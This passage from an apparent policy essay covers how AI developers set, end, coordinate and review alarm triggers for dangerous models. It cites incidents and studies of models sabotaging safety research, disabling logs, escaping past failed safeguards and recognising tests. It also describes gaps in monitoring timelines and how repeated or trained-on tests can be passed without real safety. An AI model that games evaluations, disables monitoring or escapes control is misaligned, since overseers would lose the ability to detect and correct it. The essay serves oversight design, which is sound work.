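In a second study, Bolton and Katok told some students how the recommendation was calculated. The explanation did not significantly change how often they followed it, although it slightly reduced the damage from false alarms. A notice should therefore include the number even if it explains the method. It should also give the reason for the particular alarm, to limit the loss of trust if that alarm proves false.

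### Holds that a developer can reverse

A hold causes little disruption only if work can resume where it stopped. Staff need to keep a saved copy of the training run, and the hold should cover only the activity that might be dangerous. Forlini reports that OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work while its largest runs were on hold in August 2026. When OpenAI restored its riskiest research runs after the Hugging Face break-in, it first gave models a more limited way to run code.

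The stages a model passes through suggest some natural levels of response to an alarm. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes closed test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring when staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse after release. An alarm could move a model back one stage instead of stopping all work on it. The developer can take such a step before it has proof, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra.

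### Deciding beforehand when to stop

A stand-down rule sets in advance the conditions for ending the response to an alarm. Without one, a manager under pressure from a delayed launch may accept the first reassuring result, and a manager who fears blame may never find the evidence sufficient.

Ending the full response takes more evidence than ending a hold. After both tests in the worked example have fired, the probability of danger is 32 percent. To bring it below 2 percent, the developer needs a result more than 23 times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one. On another independent test as good as the follow-up, that means a score of about 0 or lower. Because 0 is the average score in an easy world, about half of harmless models would fail on the first attempt.

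A developer might then repeat the test until the model passes. A dangerous model would pass a single attempt only 0.6 percent of the time, but it would pass at least one of ten independent attempts about 6 percent of the time. A stand-down rule should therefore count every attempt. It should also forbid training the model on the test, since the model could learn to pass without becoming safer.

Staff must be able to meet the condition for ending a response. OpenAI treats a complete safety case for a training run as an aspiration, because each new level of ability makes models more complex in unforeseen ways. A rule that required a complete case might keep a response in force for years. A short list of conditions, such as a repaired fault and a clean result on a new test, is easier to check.

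Work can also resume in steps. After OpenAI suspended access to its model for long tasks, it improved the model's alignment, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions and gave users more control, then restored limited access. Each step gives the developer more evidence while the possible damage is still small.

### Agreeing on what a signal means

Organisations lose time if they wait until an emergency to discuss what a signal means, as Anthropic and American officials did in June 2026. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha proposes a registry of response plans to prevent such delays. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state what evidence would make them act, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority would then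 check the plans for gaps and conflicts.

The organisations would need to know only how the others intend to respond, even if they disagree about how likely each scenario is. Mengesha points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard categories for nuclear incidents, which let countries interpret a report quickly. AI companies' present policies don't cover, for example, a model that copies itself out of a company's network but then fails to improve itself. One company might call that a successful containment and another a catastrophe in progress.

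Mengesha suggests rewarding good plans with lighter regulation or access to public computing power. Companies might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger fired. The bond would make their commitments more credible, but it would also give them a reason to set thresholds so high that the triggers never fire. The authority would therefore have to examine the thresholds as well as the promises. Nobody has tried such a registry for AI, and Mengesha expects companies to resist written triggers because they limit managers' freedom.

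### A filled-in trigger

The trigger below applies these choices to the worked example. The danger, deadlines and scores are invented, and a real developer would need its own estimates of costs and error rates.

| Part | What the trigger says |
|---|---|
| Danger | The model may sabotage its developer's safety research. |
| Signal | Staff run the screening test once, before they give the model access to research systems. |
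| Hold | If the score is above −0.38, the computer system automatically pauses the model's training and denies it access to research code and the internet. Staff keep a saved copy of the training run. |
| Notice | Within a day, managers receive the score, the probability and the reason. For example: "Score 0.2, about a 5 percent chance of danger. The model disabled a log in 3 of 200 trials." |
| Follow-up | A separate team has seven days to test the model's internal activity on new tasks. |
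| End of the hold | If the follow-up score is 0.41 or lower, work resumes the same day. |
| Full response | The developer halts the project and looks for the cause if the follow-up score is above 0.41 or the team has no result after seven days. It does so immediately if the screening score is above 1.94. |
| End of the full response | Staff have removed the cause, and a test that nobody used in training puts the chance of danger below 2 percent. An outside reviewer sees the results of every attempt. |
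| Authority | The head of safety can start either response. Nobody may change a threshold while a response is in force. |
| Other organisations | Those that have agreed to share plans receive the alarm level, the probability and the reason within a day. |

If the follow-up test clears the model, the probability of danger is about 0.5 percent, lower than the 0.9 percent for a model that never set off the alarm. If the team has no result after a week, the full response begins, because even the weakest screening alarm means a 2 percent chance of danger. This also gives everyone who wants work to resume a reason to finish the test on time. A developer whose full response cost 25 would need a 50 percent chance of danger to justify it, so after most alarms it should let the hold lapse rather than begin the full response.

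A screening score above 1.94 means at least a 40 percent chance of danger. Skipping the hold above that score leads to an immediate full response in a third of hard worlds and only 3 percent of easy ones, and slightly reduces the expected loss, from 5.60 to 5.58.

### Ignored levels, permanent holds and sudden dangers

Staff may ignore the lowest level, as the students did when they acted on only one yellow warning in 34. If staff carried out only half of the holds, the expected cost would rise from 5.6 to 7.8, which is far worse than always responding. This is why the hold in the model trigger is automatic. A level that requires no action is best left out, because people learn from it that some alarms don't matter. A low level can also give managers an excuse to choose the hold when the evidence justifies the full response, so the scores should determine the level.

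Critics may also expect temporary measures to become permanent, which can happen without any new evidence of danger. In August 2026, OpenAI said that much of its work with Astra was still on hold until staff could move it to more secure systems, starting with safety research. How long a hold lasts can therefore depend on how many engineers are available. In the worked example, a permanent full response would cost 6.0, only 0.4 more than two stages. But if the full response cost 10, making it permanent would cost 15, while never responding would cost 10. Costly responses therefore need to expire unless someone justifies them again, though low-cost monitoring can continue with an occasional review.

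A more serious worry is that the disaster may happen during the hold. If the hold does nothing to prevent it, and in a hard world the chance of disaster before the follow-up test is complete exceeds about 5 percent, an immediate full response is better. The hold should therefore stop the risky activity itself, not just start an investigation while the model keeps running.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule for security alerts leaves a gap of this kind. The limit starts only when staff receive the alert, which OpenAI aims to send within 30 minutes after its monitoring finds something concerning. A dangerous activity could therefore continue for an hour even if everyone met the deadlines. Pausing first and investigating afterwards would close most of the gap but cause more interruptions. A half-hour pause does little harm to a research run that can resume from a saved copy.

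A hold can't help if a model becomes dangerous between two tests or escapes before anyone has screened it. The developer then has only the precautions that were already in place, such as an isolated test environment and protected model weights. A developer that thinks a sudden jump in ability is likely should therefore keep those precautions in place all the time.

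## Judging a trigger by its record

After a few years, a trigger's record will probably consist mostly of alarms that no disaster followed. When disasters are rare, a well-set trigger and a useless one can have almost the same record, so a reviewer can learn little from counting false alarms.

### What an unfulfilled warning shows

Suppose a warner gives each new AI model a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and a sceptic gives it no chance at all. Each time nothing happens, an observer should multiply the odds in the warner's favour by 0.95, because the warner thought that outcome 95 percent likely and the sceptic was certain of it. After ten models without a disaster, the odds are about 0.60 times what they were at the start. Someone who first thought the two equally likely to be right should still give the warner a 37 percent chance of being right. If the warner had said 50 percent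 each time, that chance would now be 0.1 percent.

| Chance of disaster stated each time | Odds left after 3 quiet outcomes | Odds left after 10 | Quiet outcomes that cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 114 |
| 5% | 86% | 60% | 45 |
| 20% | 51% | 11% | 11 |
| 50% | 13% | 0.1% | 4 |

In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, Alexander applies the same calculation to the fear that sending Ukraine new weapons would provoke a nuclear strike. If one theory puts the chance of a strike at 2 percent for each new weapon and the other puts it at zero, someone who began by thinking the theories equally likely should still give the first a 48.5 percent chance after three deliveries without a strike.

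In a modern version of the fable, the boy who cries wolf says there is a 5 percent chance of one. The villagers call him an alarmist after one quiet night and stay in bed on the third, when a wolf eats them all. They dismissed him too soon. If they had thought it equally likely that he was accurate or that there were no wolves, two quiet nights should have lowered their confidence in him only from 50 to 47 percent. But the story is told as if his 5 percent was about right, which is what the villagers needed to find out. An accurate boy would give an average of 19 false alarms for every real wolf, and the chance of a wolf within his first three warnings would be only 14 percent. In a valley without wolves, a boy who said 5 percent at every rustle would have the same record for weeks. It would take 59 quiet warnings in a row before the chance of an accurate boy having such a run fell below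 5 percent.

The arithmetic also assumes that the danger is the same each time. Alexander is more interested in dangers that grow, as in his example of a patient who keeps raising the dose of a drug. If both sides expected the early doses to be harmless, the patient's survival is hardly evidence for either side. The analogy fits hacking well, since it would have been surprising if AI had never become able to break into important systems. It fits misalignment less well. Every drug is toxic at some dose, but nothing guarantees that some later model will have bad aims, even though a more capable model could do more harm if it did. The analogy therefore supports testing each new model, but gives little reason to assume that misalignment must eventually appear.

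### Warners whom nobody can refute

People who repeatedly warn of a disaster deserve no special trust if they can excuse every failed warning by saying the disaster might come next time. Alexander accepts this and imagines a character called Penny Panic, who says before every American election that the Republicans will make themselves dictators if they win. Nothing makes a dictatorship more likely with each election, so her warnings should carry less weight each time they fail, and the drop should be steeper if she sounds sure. Suppose a listener trusts her estimate of 90 percent and their own estimate of almost zero equally, which gives a combined estimate of 45 percent. After three Republican terms without a dictatorship, the combined estimate should fall to 0.09 percent.

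This works only if the warner gives a number. Forecasters can then use a scoring rule such as the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. On a quiet night, a boy who said 50 percent scores 0.25, a boy who said 5 percent scores 0.0025 and a sceptic who said zero scores 0. If a wolf comes, the 5 percent boy scores 0.9025 and the sceptic scores 1. That difference cancels the lead the sceptic gained over the 5 percent boy in 39 quiet nights.

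Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object that scores can't reveal who overestimates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1 percent. A judge using the Brier score would need about a trillion forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of identifying the better forecaster. With the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the judge would need about a hundred million. The logarithmic score also gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigned zero probability to an event that happened, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the high end of their range.

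Those numbers are so large partly because only one event in a hundred in the set-up has a true probability below 1 percent. If every forecast concerned a very rare event, 299 forecasts in a row without the event happening would cast serious doubt on someone who kept saying 1 percent. The objection still holds for AI catastrophes, because nobody will have 299 comparable cases.

Someone warning of a disaster can partly avoid this problem by also forecasting the steps that would come before it. A developer that sees a 5 percent chance of danger might also forecast a 30 percent chance that an outside team will get the model to disable its own monitoring by the end of March. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes frequent tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, with a running record of each forecaster's accuracy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*,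 a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that such records make forecasters accountable.

In a 2022 tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, 38 of which have since been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the progress that AI later made on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 24.6 percent. People who expected slow progress were therefore wrong on questions they had agreed to in advance. But accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with beliefs about long-term risk. Dated forecasts can therefore show that a warner misjudges what models will be able to do, but they are much weaker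 evidence about whether those abilities will lead to a catastrophe.

### Alarms that look false because people acted

When people heed a warning and nothing happens, either the danger was never there or their response removed it. The millennium bug is the usual example, and the dispute over it shows what evidence can tell the two explanations apart.

The economist John Quiggin thinks most of the money spent preparing for Y2K was wasted. Quiggin (2004), in *The Y2K scare*, puts the worldwide cost at up to $500 billion and points to countries that spent little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the problem, yet neither suffered serious failures. There was also evidence before 2000. The consultancy Gartner had estimated that 35 percent of failures would occur during 1999, as organisations began financial years that ran into 2000.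 Nobody reported the failure of a critical system that year, so Quiggin argues that the best forecast for 2000 was also no critical failures. He thinks most organisations should have waited and repaired whatever broke.

Defenders of the effort reply that the comparison with unprepared countries is unfair. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*, which puts the cost of preparation at about $300 billion, notes that suppliers issued software repairs worldwide, so countries that did little still benefited from others' work. There is also direct evidence of faults. Martyn Thomas, who led Deloitte Consulting's international work on the bug, recalls in Gulf Times that a fault in Britain's Rapier anti-aircraft missile system would have stopped it from firing, and that a tenth of Visa's card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999.

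Both sides can be largely right. The faults that Thomas describes show that the danger was real, but not that every office computer needed checking in advance. Italy repaired only its critical systems, which seems to have been enough. More than 70 percent of American companies had some failure before the date and fixed it so quickly that the public hardly noticed. This is evidence that faults were common, and also that many organisations could have waited for faults to appear before fixing them.

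Governments could have learned more about what their repairs prevented if they had planned to. Quiggin found that Australia's account of its programme was a self-congratulatory 17-page report that made no attempt to compare costs and benefits. An engineer can show that a repair prevented harm by keeping an unrepaired copy of the system, setting its clock forward and recording what breaks. Comparisons with people who did not respond are also useful if they were equally exposed and nobody else's response protected them.

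AI developers can run the first kind of check more easily than most. A developer that halts training to correct a model can keep the uncorrected version and test it in a closed environment. If the old version attacks its monitoring and the corrected one doesn't, the halt probably prevented such an attack. OpenAI ran a check of this kind after the Hugging Face break-in, and the tests suggested that its public safeguards would have stopped the attack.

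### Near misses

A reviewer with no disasters to count can learn from near misses, which are far more common. Suppose a disaster requires three safeguards to fail, and each fails independently in one run out of ten. In 1,000 runs, we would expect one disaster and 27 runs in which exactly two safeguards failed. A developer who studied those 27 runs could notice and fix a weakness long before the disaster. The estimate would be too optimistic if one flaw could defeat all three safeguards at once.

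Weather researchers have argued that a simple count of hits and false alarms leaves out how far wrong each warning was. In 2007, Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues proposed that forecasters judge a warning by its error in the time, place and strength of a storm. A warning that missed a tornado by two minutes would then rate better than one that missed by two hours. Their scale runs from unwarned and under-warned events, through perfectly warned ones, to over-warned and falsely warned ones.

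A later study by a different Barnes, with Brotzge and Erickson, indicates how much difference this could make. *Tornado False Alarms on Days with No Reported Tornadoes* examined 13,593 false alarms in the United States from 2000 to 2004. Only 31.6 percent fell on days without a confirmed tornado anywhere in the local forecast office's area. The rest came on days when at least one tornado touched down there, though it might have been many miles or hours away. On one day in September 2004, as Hurricane Ivan approached, the Tallahassee office issued 70 false alarms while 18 tornadoes struck its area. The standard statistic counts those 70 the same way as the 40 that the Nashville office issued on a day in February 2000 with no tornado.

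OpenAI's September 2026 escape was a near miss because a person had to stop the run by hand after two safeguards failed. Recording only how little harm followed would leave out how few safeguards were left. But people who raise a false alarm can always call it a near miss, so reviewers should define the term beforehand, for example by counting only cases in which a model took a forbidden action and at least one safeguard failed to stop it.

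### Trying the criteria on real incidents

Even a carefully worded trigger may be hard to apply to a real event. In *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026) looked for rules to decide when an AI incident needs an international response. They drew 27 possible criteria from AI laws and from fields such as aviation, nuclear safety and finance, and kept eight. These include whether AI caused the incident, how severe and reversible the harm is, whether it is crossing borders and whether the incident was a near miss. They arranged the criteria in a flowchart and applied it to ten incidents and to variants that changed details such as the number of countries affected.

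| Outcome | Incidents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 5 | Spies linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to attack critical infrastructure; thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent |
| Alert | 2 | Researchers found an exposed database holding 1.5 million access tokens for AI agents |
| Discard | 3 | Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot in which nobody had confirmed a role for AI |

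The criteria worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the spying, but badly for harm that builds up from many small cases. Neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reported among ChatGPT users counted as severe in any single category, and both reached the top outcome only because they crossed borders. The exposed database caused little harm because the researchers who found it reported it, but it qualified under the near-miss criterion.

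Gomez and colleagues conclude that existing rules will miss incidents if they require confirmed harm. A company may know that someone has stolen its model's weights but never learn what the thief did with them. Rules also fail if they use legal terms that nobody can measure quickly, or treat a continuing problem as a single event. For continuing problems, the team recommends an alarm that fires when harm rises above an agreed baseline, because an alarm that is always on provides no information.

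The study is better at finding gaps than at showing that the criteria are reliable. It gives no figures for agreement between assessors, and the team accepts that other people might judge the same incidents differently. The designers chose the ten incidents themselves and counted the criteria as working when the results seemed sensible to them. To test reliability properly, separate groups would need to classify the same incidents without consulting each other. Agreement would not show that the threshold is right, because two groups can apply a bad rule in the same way.

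### Tests that lose their value

A trigger can also get worse even if its wording doesn't change. Anthropic's models now pass most of the company's quick biology tests, and a trigger based on a test that every new model passes would fire every time.

A moving comparison has the opposite effect. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* warns that many developers judge a new model against existing AI systems, which can gradually make an intolerable risk seem normal. If each model may be 20 percent more dangerous than the one before, the tenth successor can be six times as dangerous as the original without any model crossing the threshold. OpenAI's biology threshold avoids this by comparing models with the tools available in 2021.

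Models are also getting better at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell test transcripts from real conversations. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the newest model from each of the three companies with closed models did best. The study measured how well models recognise tests when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or change their behaviour as a result.

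Evidence is mixed on whether models behave more safely when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, examined hazardous tasks in which the model's reasoning was visible. Models suspected a test in 19 percent of cases when they gave a single answer, but in only 6 percent when they controlled the robot step by step. One model acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others. If suspicion caused that whole difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, testers would measure an unsafe rate of 36 percent instead of 39, a small error. If the model recognised every test, they would measure 24 percent. But suspicion may not have caused the difference, and in one episode a model decided that it was probably in a test where the correct answer was to refuse, then went ahead anyway.

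*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. The paper also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test. That decision was reasonable, but it leaves the developer without a result, so a trigger needs a rule for this case. Under a precautionary default, the developer treats a test that the model has recognised as if it had not been run.

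Developers can sometimes repair such a test. The same paper describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. They then adjusted the model's internal activity so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Only people with access to the model's internals can do this, and a method that works on a deliberately trained behaviour may fail on one that arose by itself.

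### Justified and convenient revisions

Developers must be able to revise thresholds, since early ones rest on guesses. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) says companies have set theirs ad hoc and with limited justification. Some were probably too low, and if companies could never loosen a threshold, they would be less willing to set cautious ones. But a company is most tempted to find fault with a threshold when its next model is about to cross it.

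*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compared successive versions of seven developers' safety frameworks. Of 306 significant changes to existing commitments, 75 percent weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The companies also added 173 commitments. Where a company had published an account of its revision, readers could not fully identify 64 percent of the significant changes from that account, and it gave no hint of 30 percent. Weakened commitments were harder to identify than strengthened ones (70 percent could not be fully identified, compared with 52 percent). Google DeepMind, for example, once defined a threshold as AI research accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from its rate in 2020–2024. The new version refers only to "historical rates", which nobody can measure a model against, although the company announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

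These figures do not prove bad faith, since a weaker commitment may be a better one. The count also treats trivial and vital promises equally, and it does not measure whether companies loosened their rules just as models approached them, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its security standard in the month the standard took effect. Zhu used language models to check the coding, and their agreement with Zhu's codes on whether a company had announced a change fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The finding that most changes were weakenings held in every check.

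California requires large developers to justify a significant change within 30 days, and the EU's code asks for a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. Zhu argues that companies can satisfy both with a general summary, and wants them to list every significant change and its direction. A marked-up copy provides most of this information. In the one marked-up revision that Zhu traced in full, the copy showed all five significant changes, while the company's written summaries left out two.

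A reader who knows what changed can then ask which number in the cost-loss rule the developer has revised. If the developer in the worked example keeps the same test, raising its threshold from −0.38 to 1.3 is right only if the response has become ten times as expensive, the chance of a hard world is 0.9 percent instead of 10, or some combination of smaller changes has the same effect. The revision is justified if the developer has evidence for one of these. If its only new information is that the next model scores 1.1, the revision is unjustified and conveniently keeps that model below the threshold.

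Competition makes this harder to judge. OpenAI's framework allows it to consider how much risk its model adds to what other companies' models already pose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* objects that this makes the risk OpenAI will accept depend on its rivals, when it should be fixed in advance. The cost-loss rule partly supports OpenAI's approach, because withholding a model prevents less harm if people can already download an equally dangerous one, so the threshold for withholding it should rise. This argument does not apply to protections against the developer's own model escaping. Nor does it show that the model is less dangerous, so a developer that relies on it should say only that withholding the model has become less useful.

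A simpler safeguard is to apply any revision that loosens a rule only to models whose training has not yet begun, so that nobody knows whom it will help. The developer should also run the old and new rules on past cases and publish the differences. If a new threshold for hacking would not have fired on Astra, for example, the developer should have a very good explanation.

### A review checklist

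Someone reviewing a trigger once a year could work through these steps:

1. Score each past warning against the probability it stated, and treat a warning without a number or a date as unscored.
2. List the near misses, using a definition written before the year began.
3. For each alarm that led to a correction, test the uncorrected model to see what the response prevented.
4. Take a random sample of the models and alerts that the trigger let pass, and examine them more thoroughly for undiscovered misses.
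5. Run the test on models known to be harmless and on models that staff have deliberately made dangerous. Replace it if the scores no longer differ.
6. Measure how well the newest model can tell the test from real use.
7. Give the same ten past cases to two people who have not discussed them, and rewrite any criterion on which they disagree.
8. Compare the present rule with the very first version as well as last year's, because a series of small revisions can add up to a large one.
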